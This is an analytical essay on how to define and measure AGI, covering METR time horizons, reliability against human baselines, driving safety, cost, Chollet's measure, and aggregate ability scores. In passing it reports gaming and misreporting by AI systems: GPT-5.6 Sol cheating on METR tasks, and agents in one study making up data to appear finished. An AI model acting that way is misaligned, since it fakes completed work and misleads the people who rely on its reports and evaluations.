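| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1.1 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 3.9 hours |
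| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 0.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours |

A constant failure rate would make the 50% horizon about three times the 80% horizon, but the measured ratio is four to ten. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, as GPT-5's results showed, and this probably explains most of the difference. A model may never solve some short tasks, which lowers its success rate on short tasks overall, while it can solve some long ones.

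The constant-rate formula therefore overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. If METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 held at every length, the model would succeed on about 14% of 49-hour tasks, compared with 0.1% under the formula. It would reach 99% success only on tasks of less than a minute, compared with about four minutes under the formula. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

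Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found another departure from a constant failure rate. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. If the failure rate were constant, a model with a 50% horizon of 15 minutes would succeed on 91% of the two-minute tasks and only 25% of the 30-minute ones. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length.

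The figures for individual models are very uncertain. METR has so few long tasks that the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so the model's unusually large gap between the two horizons may mean nothing. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could also shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. The growth rate of horizons is much more certain, changing by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

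METR couldn't settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these robust. Only the lowest makes sense for a definition that includes reliability, though, because a worker who fakes a result hasn't done what the employer asked.

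METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week here means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the gaps in the table suggest an 80% horizon of four to nine hours. The models still fell short of people on work that requires judgment and has no checkable answer.

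Results from ordinary work are much less impressive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They manage 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Naam (2026) finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the 80% horizon in September is 133 times too high for OpenAI and 177 times too high for Google, judging by the companies' internal data. That puts their real 80% horizons at about 12 and nine minutes.

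But part of that gap may come from the tasks. Suppose that 15% of the requests inside a company are impossible or too vague to carry out. A perfect worker would then complete only 85% of them, and a worker who failed at 6% of the possible ones would complete about 80%. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such requests, so a short horizon doesn't prove that a model is careless. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) made a more direct comparison with an employer's expectations by testing six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee.

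None of these horizons shows whether a model is less reliable than a person. METR bases most of its human times on successful attempts, so a professional who gave up or got the answer wrong doesn't affect the average. ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Marcus's definition requires reliability comparable to that of people, so anyone applying it needs to know how often people fail at the same tasks. An 80% success rate would be poor on a task that professionals almost always complete but excellent on one that half of them fail.

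### Guessing instead of declining

The firm Artificial Analysis measures whether models decline questions they can't answer. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets a model say that it doesn't know. The "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which the model guessed instead of saying it didn't know, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

A model with a high rate can still be right in most of its answers. Suppose one model answers 70 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 30. That makes 18 wrong answers, about a fifth of all the answers it gives. Another model gets only 30 right and guesses wrongly on a quarter of the other 70. It also gives about 18 wrong answers, but they are more than a third of its total. A user would be better off trusting the first model, even though its rate is higher. A model could also reach a rate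 of zero by refusing every question, so the rate means little without the number of correct answers.

A definition of AGI that sets an acceptable rate of bluffing needs a human baseline, because people bluff too, for example in pub quizzes and job interviews. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether a model is better or worse than a typical person at admitting ignorance. A professional standard would probably be stricter, because a pharmacist who doesn't know a dose is supposed to look it up.

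### The average driver and the careful driver

Driving is the best activity for comparing human and machine reliability, because governments and insurers have recorded human drivers' failures for decades. Marcus used driving as an example in 2023, writing that machines were not even close to handling unusual situations on the road as well as typical people do.

"As safe as the average driver" is a weaker standard than it sounds, because the average includes people who drive drunk, half asleep or while looking at a phone. Suppose that 90 out of 100 drivers have one crash per million miles, the other ten have 11, and all of them drive the same distance. The average is two crashes per million miles. A machine with 1.5 crashes per million miles would beat that average but crash more often than 90 of the 100 drivers.

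Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a different comparison. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. The wording resembles the test for careless driving in British criminal law, which compares a motorist with a competent and careful driver.

The standard of the careful and competent driver describes what ordinary people can do when they pay attention. An ordinary motorist meets it on most days but falls below it when tired or distracted, while a racing driver has far more skill than the law requires. A similar standard could be useful in a definition of AGI because it would require more reliability than people show on average, but no abilities that most people lack. Someone would still have to decide what counts as careful in fields without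 a long history of court rulings on the question.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with the average human driver. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers driverless trips up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, but these margins are large. In the example of the 100 drivers, an 85% reduction would lower the rate to 0.3 crashes per million miles, well below even the careful group's rate.

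Waymo has also tested its system against a model of a careful driver. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation and replaced one of the drivers. A simulated human who was sober and never looked away from the danger avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's system avoided 75%. This comparison is closer to the British standard, although it used a small number of crashes and a simulated driver more attentive than any real person.

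The evidence on the worst errors is thinner. American drivers have a little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would average less than one over 56.7 million miles, and a clean record over that distance would show very little. Machines can also fail together in a way that people don't. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked the streets. Stopping is a way of declining, and it is usually the safe choice for a single car in an unclear situation, but a whole fleet that stops at once can hold up an ambulance.

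## Efficiency in cost, speed and learning

A system that does a job properly every time may still cost too much to use, or may have needed more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime. Efficiency in producing results depends on how much money and time a system spends on each task, while efficiency in learning depends on how much experience it needs before it can do the task at all. A chess program that practised on millions of games is more efficient at playing than a child who has played 50, because it can choose a strong move for a fraction of a penny while the child may take ten minutes to find a weaker one. The child is more efficient at learning, because they can play after far fewer games.

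### Human-level at what price

AI Impacts distinguishes between "human-level" AI that does what a person does at any cost and AI that does it for what a person would charge. Suppose an accountant charges $300 to prepare a small firm's accounts, and an AI system does them equally well for $3,000. The system is human-level at any cost, but no small firm would use it. If the price dropped to $30, firms would start replacing their accountants, even though the system's work was no better.

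AI Impacts considers whether AI can match humans at no greater cost the relevant test for questions about jobs, very fast economic growth, and whether AI companies could use AI to speed up their own research. Ability regardless of cost matters more for how people will react to human-level AI, and for whether it might seize resources illegally and cause destruction. For example, a government might pay ten times a hacker's salary for a machine that breaks into a rival's computers.

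If the definition of AGI includes cost, a system could become AGI when electricity gets cheaper, with no change in what it can do. Such a definition also needs another reference class for wages, which differ several-fold between countries for the same job. The survey definition "better and more cheaply than human workers" doesn't specify whose wages count. It is clearer to define AGI by ability and state the cost separately, as in "matches the median accountant at ten times the cost".

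A machine can be worth more than a worker without being intelligent. AI Impacts points out that companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, and that a microscope might count as "super-human" by that measure.

Speed needs its own figure too. A system that works 100 times more slowly than a person, at no greater cost, could write an annual report if it started early enough, but it could not drive a car. AI Impacts warns that the first human-level systems might be much slower than people as well as more expensive.

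### What the same work costs

AI agents have usually been faster and cheaper than people, but worse at the work. PPC Land's *AI agents complete human work 88% faster* describes a study in which human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task and agents took 88.6% less time. eWeek's *AI Agents vs Human Workers* reports that the agents cost 90% to 96% less, which would be about $1 to $2.50 per task. But people succeeded more often at every type of task, and the agents sometimes made up data to appear to have finished. The study used models such as GPT-4o, which are now well out of date.

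The price advantage can also disappear as tasks get longer. A chart published with METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows how the length of task each model can manage grows as METR spends more on running it. The chart puts the cost of a human software engineer at about $120 an hour. Replacing an hour of that work with GPT-5 costs about $13 when the tasks take a person 45 minutes, but about $120 when they take two hours. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the cost is about $350 on tasks of an hour and a half. The models fail about half the tasks at these lengths, so each successful hour costs about twice as much. METR had to estimate some of OpenAI's prices, and the exact figures may be too high.

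An employer also has to pay for checking the work and redoing what the AI gets wrong. How much this adds to the cost depends on the AI's success rate. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* compared three tests of real or realistic work, on which success rates varied widely.

| Test | Average time for a person | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index (real freelance projects) | 29 hours | 4% |
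| Difficult tasks in fields such as consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% |

Suppose a person charges $50 an hour, an AI attempt costs $10, and checking the result takes a person a tenth as long as doing the job. A person would charge $350 for a seven-hour job. If the employer tries the AI first and it succeeds 74% of the time, the average cost is $136, made up of $10 for the attempt, $35 for checking and $91 for the jobs a person has to redo. A person would charge $1,450 for a 29-hour project. With a 4% success rate, trying the AI first raises the average cost to $1,547, and the employer would lose money even if the attempt were free.

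AI scores have risen since February, but a system with a low price per attempt is efficient only if it succeeds often enough to cover the cost of checking its work. In this example, the AI has to succeed on about 11% of the freelance projects before it saves the employer money.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Price and speed describe how a system performs once it has a skill, but François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, defines intelligence by how the skill is acquired. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) equates a system's intelligence with its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the task differed from its practice. By this definition, if two people start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at an unfamiliar game, the one who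 ends up playing better is the more intelligent, at least for games of that kind.

Chollet also gives a formula. For a system that has to reach a set level of skill on each task, it is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the required skill and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on reaching it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. The fraction contains the main idea:

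- $P$, the system's priors, is the share of the solution that it had before training began.
- $E$, its experience, is the relevant new information that it received during training.
- $GD$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the system could not have obtained just from its starting knowledge and the simplest method that worked in training.

Prior knowledge, experience and difficulty are all measured as fractions of the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. Suppose two systems both start with a fifth of the solution ($P = 0.2$) and learn a task with a difficulty of 0.5. One takes in each piece of evidence the first time, so its experience is 0.8 and its score is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. The other has to see most of the evidence repeatedly before taking it in, so its experience is 1.8 and its score is 0.5/(0.2 + 1.8), or 0.25. They end up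 equally skilled, but the quick learner scores twice as high on this task. Further lessons wouldn't lower the quick learner's score, because information counts as experience only if it is new to the learner.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task. In practice, Chollet recommends using tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, limiting practice to an amount a person could manage, and listing the knowledge that the test assumes. To compare systems with people, he would assume only what humans seem to know from birth about objects, other agents, small numbers and space.

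Under this definition, a large collection of trained skills is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a program skills without making it more intelligent. They can write the solution into the program, as the makers of chess computers did, or supply enormous amounts of training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations with the right response to each, and responds to a new situation as it would to the most similar stored one. With enough data it could play any video game well, but it would have learned almost nothing that helped with a different game.

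Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Yet it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Players who were not champions also found reliable ways to beat it within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it.

This is a good reason not to measure intelligence by counting skills. But some skills are better evidence than others. A model that passes an exam after training on thousands of similar papers may have learned only that exam, whereas a model that solves a previously unsolved problem can't have copied the answer. In 2019 Chollet thought that the neural networks of the day could cope only with situations close to their training data. That no longer plausibly describes the best models, given the new mathematics they have produced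 and the 99.9% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. That score still covers only part of Chollet's fraction, because it counts the moves a system makes in a game but not what the system learned beforehand.

Chollet's formula counts a model's prior knowledge against it only if that knowledge is relevant to the task. A model learning a new puzzle is penalized for having practised on similar puzzles, but hardly at all for having read about French history. Nobody can say exactly how much of a language model's training is relevant to a given puzzle, so the formula is hard to apply to language models, the systems people most want to compare.

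*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. That doubt seems right, because a retired judge who now learns slowly may still have excellent judgment, which most people would call intelligence. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition.

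His proposal for comparing machines with people also mixes the standards discussed so far. The machine should be able to learn the tasks that a typical human can learn, but the comparison should look at how efficiently it reaches the skill of a human expert. A full test would therefore need to cover the range of tasks an ordinary person can learn, measure performance against a specialist's, and record how much practice people need to reach that level. Because some people need more practice than others, "as efficient as a human" needs to specify which group of learners is the standard.

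Slow learning matters less to an employer in a machine than in a person, because the developer pays to train the machine once and can then copy the result. Suppose it costs $1 million to teach a model a job and $10,000 to teach a person. If 10,000 copies of the model do the job, the training costs $100 per copy. If only one worker is needed, training a person is 100 times cheaper. Machines that learn inefficiently can therefore still take over common work, while people keep an advantage in rare or new work.

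### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, also thinks learning matters more than stored skill. In 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." But LeCun wants to drop the term AGI. In an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called it a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized", and said Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

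In February 2026, LeCun and three other researchers proposed Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a replacement for AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) defines SAI as AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. The proposed measure is how quickly a system learns new skills. An SAI doesn't have to be good at everything at once. It might know no Portuguese today, as long as it could learn to translate it better than people do.

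They reject the existing definitions of AGI for failing at least one of three tests. A definition must describe something possible, not contradict itself, and allow researchers to measure progress towards it.

| Definition | Main fault, according to Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Impossible, because the range includes every computable environment |
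| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult | Contradictory, because human abilities are not general |
| Chollet: efficient learning over a scope of tasks | Contradictory, because Chollet says humans are general only "in a limited sense" |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Impossible to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

The charge of contradiction holds only if "general" means "able to do anything", and people rarely use the word that way. A general hospital doesn't treat every disease, and Morris and colleagues ask only for most cognitive tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the reply that they are arguing about semantics. They answer that words matter when they name a field's goal, partly because a narrow idea of the goal could misdirect research. That may be a reason to choose a better name, but it doesn't make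 a definition with a stated range of tasks inconsistent.

The complaint about assessment applies to SAI as well. Researchers can measure how fast a system learns, but they still have to choose what it should learn, and there are as many possible tasks to learn as to perform. A system might learn card games in minutes but need months to learn plumbing, so its "speed of adaptation" would depend on how many card games the test included.

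### Whether humans are general

Goldfeder and colleagues use chess to show how specialised people are. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but computers beat him easily, and such programs are no longer hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people mistake their abilities for general ones because they can't see their own blind spots. LeCun made the same point more bluntly in a podcast: "Chess. We suck." His explanation was that the brain lacks the memory to search through possible moves.

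The example shows that humans are far from the best possible chess players, but generality depends on the range of things a system can learn, not how well it does one of them. A chess engine that beats Carlsen can't learn to cook. Chess is even slight evidence against the idea that people are specialised for survival, since most people can learn to play passably even though evolution never selected for chess ability.

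Chollet has better examples. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when psychologists asked them to find the longest route, they did worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. People can fit shapes together in two dimensions and, with more trouble, in three, but hardly at all in four. These tasks are easy to state and have plenty of structure, so the failures show limits in the kinds of problem human minds handle well.

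In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains are general in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. With enough time, memory and data, he said, such a system could learn anything computable. He also used the chess example to support his own view, saying it was amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

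The invention of chess is strong evidence of the range of human intelligence. The appeal to Turing machines is weaker, because a home computer from the 1980s is also an approximate Turing machine and nobody would call it generally intelligent. General intelligence depends on how much a mind can learn with the time and memory it actually has.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply similarly. They deny confusing the two ideas, and say that people have neither universal intelligence, which means acting well in every computable environment, nor the ability to adapt to any computable task. They don't think it is obvious that brains are roughly Turing machines, but even if brains are, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can deal with only a "tiny sliver" of all possible problems.

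That is true, but nearly all possible problems are useless. Most amount to memorising a table of random numbers, and a person who can't learn a billion-entry table of this kind is barely less intelligent for it. Chollet reasonably concludes that people are general over a wide but limited range. He therefore argues that researchers should measure AI against people, because the range of human tasks is the only one we know how to assess. Goldfeder and colleagues start from the same limits but conclude that human performance is the wrong reference point.

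### What the No Free Lunch theorem assumes

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that true generality is impossible. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s, which shows that all learning methods do equally well on average across all possible problems.

Suppose it has rained for three days and a forecaster has to predict the fourth. Four days of wet or dry weather can follow 16 patterns. Only two begin with three wet days, one ending wet and the other dry. If all 16 patterns are equally likely, the rule "tomorrow will be like today" is right half the time, and so is the opposite rule. Under that assumption no rule can do better, because past weather gives no information about future weather.

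Real weather isn't like that, and neither are most things people want to predict. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make the difference precise by looking at how far a computer can compress data. If $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces a random string $x$ of $n$ bits, then

$$P(K(x) \le n-k) \le 2^{1-k}$$

At most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. The real datasets tested compress much further, so they can't be random samples from all possible data. Neural networks designed for recognising pictures also found the patterns in tables of non-visual data, including flight delays, after the tables were converted into images. Simple structure seems to be common enough that one learner can exploit it in very different subjects.

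Later versions of the theorem do not need every possible problem, but they still need an unusual collection. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, explains the condition for methods that search for the best solution. If one problem is to find the highest point in a landscape, the collection must also include every landscape made by shuffling the same heights among the locations, and all of them must be equally likely. Most of those landscapes have no slopes to follow, so walking uphill is no better than wandering. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, find that problems of practical interest are unlikely to form such a collection. McDermott therefore disputes the common claim that the theorem requires a specialised method for each field, since ordinary methods may already suit the structured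 problems people care about.

David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, says in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that they were never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely. But showing that real problems are not equally likely doesn't establish which method to use. A method does well when its built-in assumptions fit the problems it is used on, and only evidence about those problems can show whether the assumptions fit.

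The theorem therefore rules out a learner that beats chance on average over every conceivable problem, but not one that learns nearly everything people do. Goldfeder and colleagues apply it most directly to definitions that cover "literally anything computable", where it has some force. They then use it to argue that specialists will beat generalists in practice, which it can't show without evidence about the actual tasks. If it could, it would also count against their own SAI, because the theorem is about learning and SAI is supposed to learn any task humans can do. If limiting the tasks to human and useful ones exempts SAI from the theorem, the same limit exempts most definitions of AGI.

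Their other argument for specialisation is that a system with a fixed amount of energy can use more of it on each task if it has fewer tasks. If the number of tasks is infinite, the share for each falls to zero. They say that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either. This is plausible for those two tasks, which have little in common, but the argument is weaker when tasks share skills. Suppose each of ten office jobs takes 100 units of training, of which 80 go on reading, writing and reasoning that all ten jobs need. Ten separate specialists would need 1,000 units, while one system that learns the common part once would need 80 plus ten times 20, or 280.

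Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share a structure and can hurt when they compete. They also note that some large models send each request to a specialised part of the network, which they see as a concession to specialisation. But such a model is still a single system that can do many things, which is all that most definitions of AGI require.

### What "exceed humans" leaves open

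Goldfeder and colleagues require SAI to learn tasks outside human ability only if the tasks have "utility", which they leave undefined. They mention economic value and social agreement as options and say the choice makes little difference to their argument. But it makes a large difference to which tasks the definition covers. Decoding whale songs, for example, has little economic value but might matter a great deal to biologists, so whether an SAI must be able to learn it depends on what "utility" means.

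"Exceed humans" doesn't specify which humans, a gap it shares with the definitions they criticise. In chess, it could mean learning to beat the median adult, the median club player or Carlsen. Their example suggests Carlsen, and "superhuman" usually means better than everyone, but the definition leaves this unstated. If it means the best human at each task, SAI requires a system to outperform the top specialists in every field, although the system can learn the fields one at a time.

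The measure also lacks a unit and a threshold. OpenAI's Dota 2 system needed 45,000 years of play to learn, but it took far less calendar time because OpenAI ran many games at once. If calendar time were the measure, a company with enough computers could make almost any system look adaptable. Goldfeder and colleagues say that learning should happen under "realistic resource constraints", but a definition would have to set those constraints before anyone could tell whether a system met it.

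### Bennett's artificial scientist

Other definitions centre on limited resources. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that such a system has finite memory and processing time, may meet new kinds of problem at any moment and has to respond in real time. On this view, a machine that solves every problem by trying all possible answers isn't very intelligent, however good its results.

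Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, builds on Wang to define AGI as a system that "adapts at least as generally as a human scientist". Such an artificial scientist would decide which questions matter, plan and run useful experiments, work out what causes what, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. Bennett counts the number of examples a system needs and the energy it uses, so the definition covers learning efficiency and part of the cost of producing results.

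Bennett also objects that Chollet's measure treats intelligence as a property of software, when a program's success can also depend on the machine that runs it. For example, a chess program that wins on a fast computer may run out of time on a slow one, and a robot's software is useless without a suitable body. Bennett therefore assesses the software, the hardware and the surroundings together. This fits well with efficiency, since energy use depends on the hardware, but a claim about "GPT-6 Astra" would then have to specify the computers and tools it runs with.

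The paper predicted that models which rely on scale alone, like GPT-4, would always struggle with novelty, because there are few examples of anything new. AI's later success on unfamiliar games and open mathematical problems makes this prediction look too pessimistic about language models in general. But that success doesn't quite refute Bennett, who expected progress to come from hybrid systems and classed OpenAI's o3 as one because it combines a trained network with step-by-step reasoning.

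The definition of AGI as an artificial scientist has a loose reference class. Bennett criticises definitions based on human-level performance as centred on people and hard to quantify, and then compares AGI with a human scientist. Scientists are highly trained specialists, and many would adapt poorly to a different field. It isn't clear whether the machine has to match a typical chemist, the most versatile scientist alive or something in between.

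Under Bennett's rule, one system is more adaptable than another only if it can complete every task the other can, and some more. This avoids having to decide how much each task counts, but two systems often can't be ranked under it. If a machine could design and run every experiment a chemist can, and thousands more, but couldn't smell a gas leak, it would be neither more nor less adaptable than the chemist.

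## Uneven abilities and the verdicts on the systems of 2026

People and the AI systems of 2026 can each do things the other can't. A yes-or-no verdict on whether a system is AGI has to combine its strengths and weaknesses, and the more uneven its abilities are, the more the verdict depends on the rule for combining them.

Suppose an AI system is at the 99.9th percentile of adults in mathematics, the 95th in programming, the 70th in writing, the 55th in reading diagrams and the 20th in remembering last week's conversations. A second system is at the 68th percentile in all five.

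| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentile | 68 | 68 |
| Lowest percentile | 20 | 68 |
| Skills at or above the median | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Skills at or above the 90th percentile | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The even system meets a typical-human standard and fails an expert one under any of these rules. The uneven system meets the typical-human standard if the rule is the average or "four skills out of five", but not if it is "all five". Unlike the even system, it is also an expert in two fields.

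Percentiles also have a ceiling. If the uneven system became better at mathematics than everyone alive, its average would rise by only 0.02 points, while moving its memory from the 20th percentile to the 25th would raise it by 1 point.

We rarely need an aggregation rule for people, because human abilities tend to go together. An employer who reads an applicant's excellent report can assume the applicant will remember writing it. That assumption fails for AI systems, which for years wrote good reports but could not recall the previous day's conversation.

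### When "human-level" means far above human level

AI Impacts argues that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than a person at many of them. The machine qualifies only when its last skill reaches human level, and its other skills keep improving until then.

Suppose a series of AI systems reaches the median adult's level in five skills at different times, and reaches the 90th percentile in each skill two years later.

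| Skill | Reaches the median | Reaches the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Year 1 | Year 3 |
| Programming | Year 3 | Year 5 |
| Writing | Year 4 | Year 6 |
| Reading diagrams | Year 6 | Year 8 |
| Remembering past weeks | Year 9 | Year 11 |

If the systems must meet the standard in all five skills, they reach the typical-human standard in year 9, when they are already experts in four of the skills, and the expert standard in year 11. If four skills are enough, they reach the typical-human standard in year 6 and the expert standard in year 8. They therefore meet the expert standard with one exception allowed before they meet the typical-human standard with none. In this example, the choice of rule moves the date by three years, one more than the choice between typical people and experts.

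The two years are an assumption, and a skill could easily stall between the median and the 90th percentile. Machines might write like an average adult for a long time before they write like a good novelist. But if the same weakest skill delays meeting both standards, and machines improve quickly once they reach the median, the standards differ much less in practice.

AI Impacts also warns that predictions about human-level AI, such as that it will take over jobs, may come true before any machine technically qualifies. A definition could avoid this by requiring a machine to be "competitive with a human" overall, with its strengths offsetting the skills it lacks. AI Impacts thinks people seldom use that version because it is hard to define meaningfully.

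### How the ten-ability score works

Hendrycks and colleagues let strengths offset weaknesses when they measure progress, because their AGI score is the sum of up to ten points for each ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
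| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. Each ability breaks down into narrower ones with their own points. Retrieving memories, for example, earns up to six points for quickly producing ideas and words and up to four for not making things up. Both models scored four on the first and zero on the second.

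Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can then grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exact questions, but two graders may give the same system different scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. The weights produce some odd results. Moving a pointer quickly, which one sample task tests by having the system draw as many circles as it can in 20 seconds, is worth one point, while all of calculus is worth two. Aguilera Briones separates the psychological theory behind the ten abilities, which was not devised to judge AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests and where to set the pass mark. The theory's long record in human testing doesn't support those later decisions.

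*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but arrives at a very different measure. It gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and divides the other half among quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A system with perfect reasoning and no sensorimotor ability would score 50%. The measure doesn't include memory storage, GPT-5's worst ability.

Full marks also require more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many people with degrees could answer neither. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in everything tested, not someone with a college degree. Their results list two AI models and no people, so we don't know what a typical graduate would score, though it would almost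 certainly be less than 100%.

### What happens to GPT-5's score under other rules

A high total score can hide a complete failure in one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storing memories, which would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for every ability alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the rule instead. If $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the scores on the ten abilities, a whole family of averages comes from one formula:

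$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. At $p = 0$, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. As $p$ goes towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for every $p$ between −1 and 1.

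| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average ($p = 1$) | 27% | 58% |
| $p = 0.5$ | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over $p$ from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the total of 57 above.)

GPT-5 is therefore either more than halfway to AGI or close to the start, depending on $p$. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% for storing memories and is otherwise unchanged. This would add only three points to the ordinary average but would raise the geometric mean from 16% to about 54%.

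The jump is this large partly because of how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5's zero makes its true geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16%. Replacing the zero with 1% of full marks would give about 39%. Fourati also defends the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, an older reasoning benchmark, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But the two scales have different units, so the similarity is very weak evidence for the measure.

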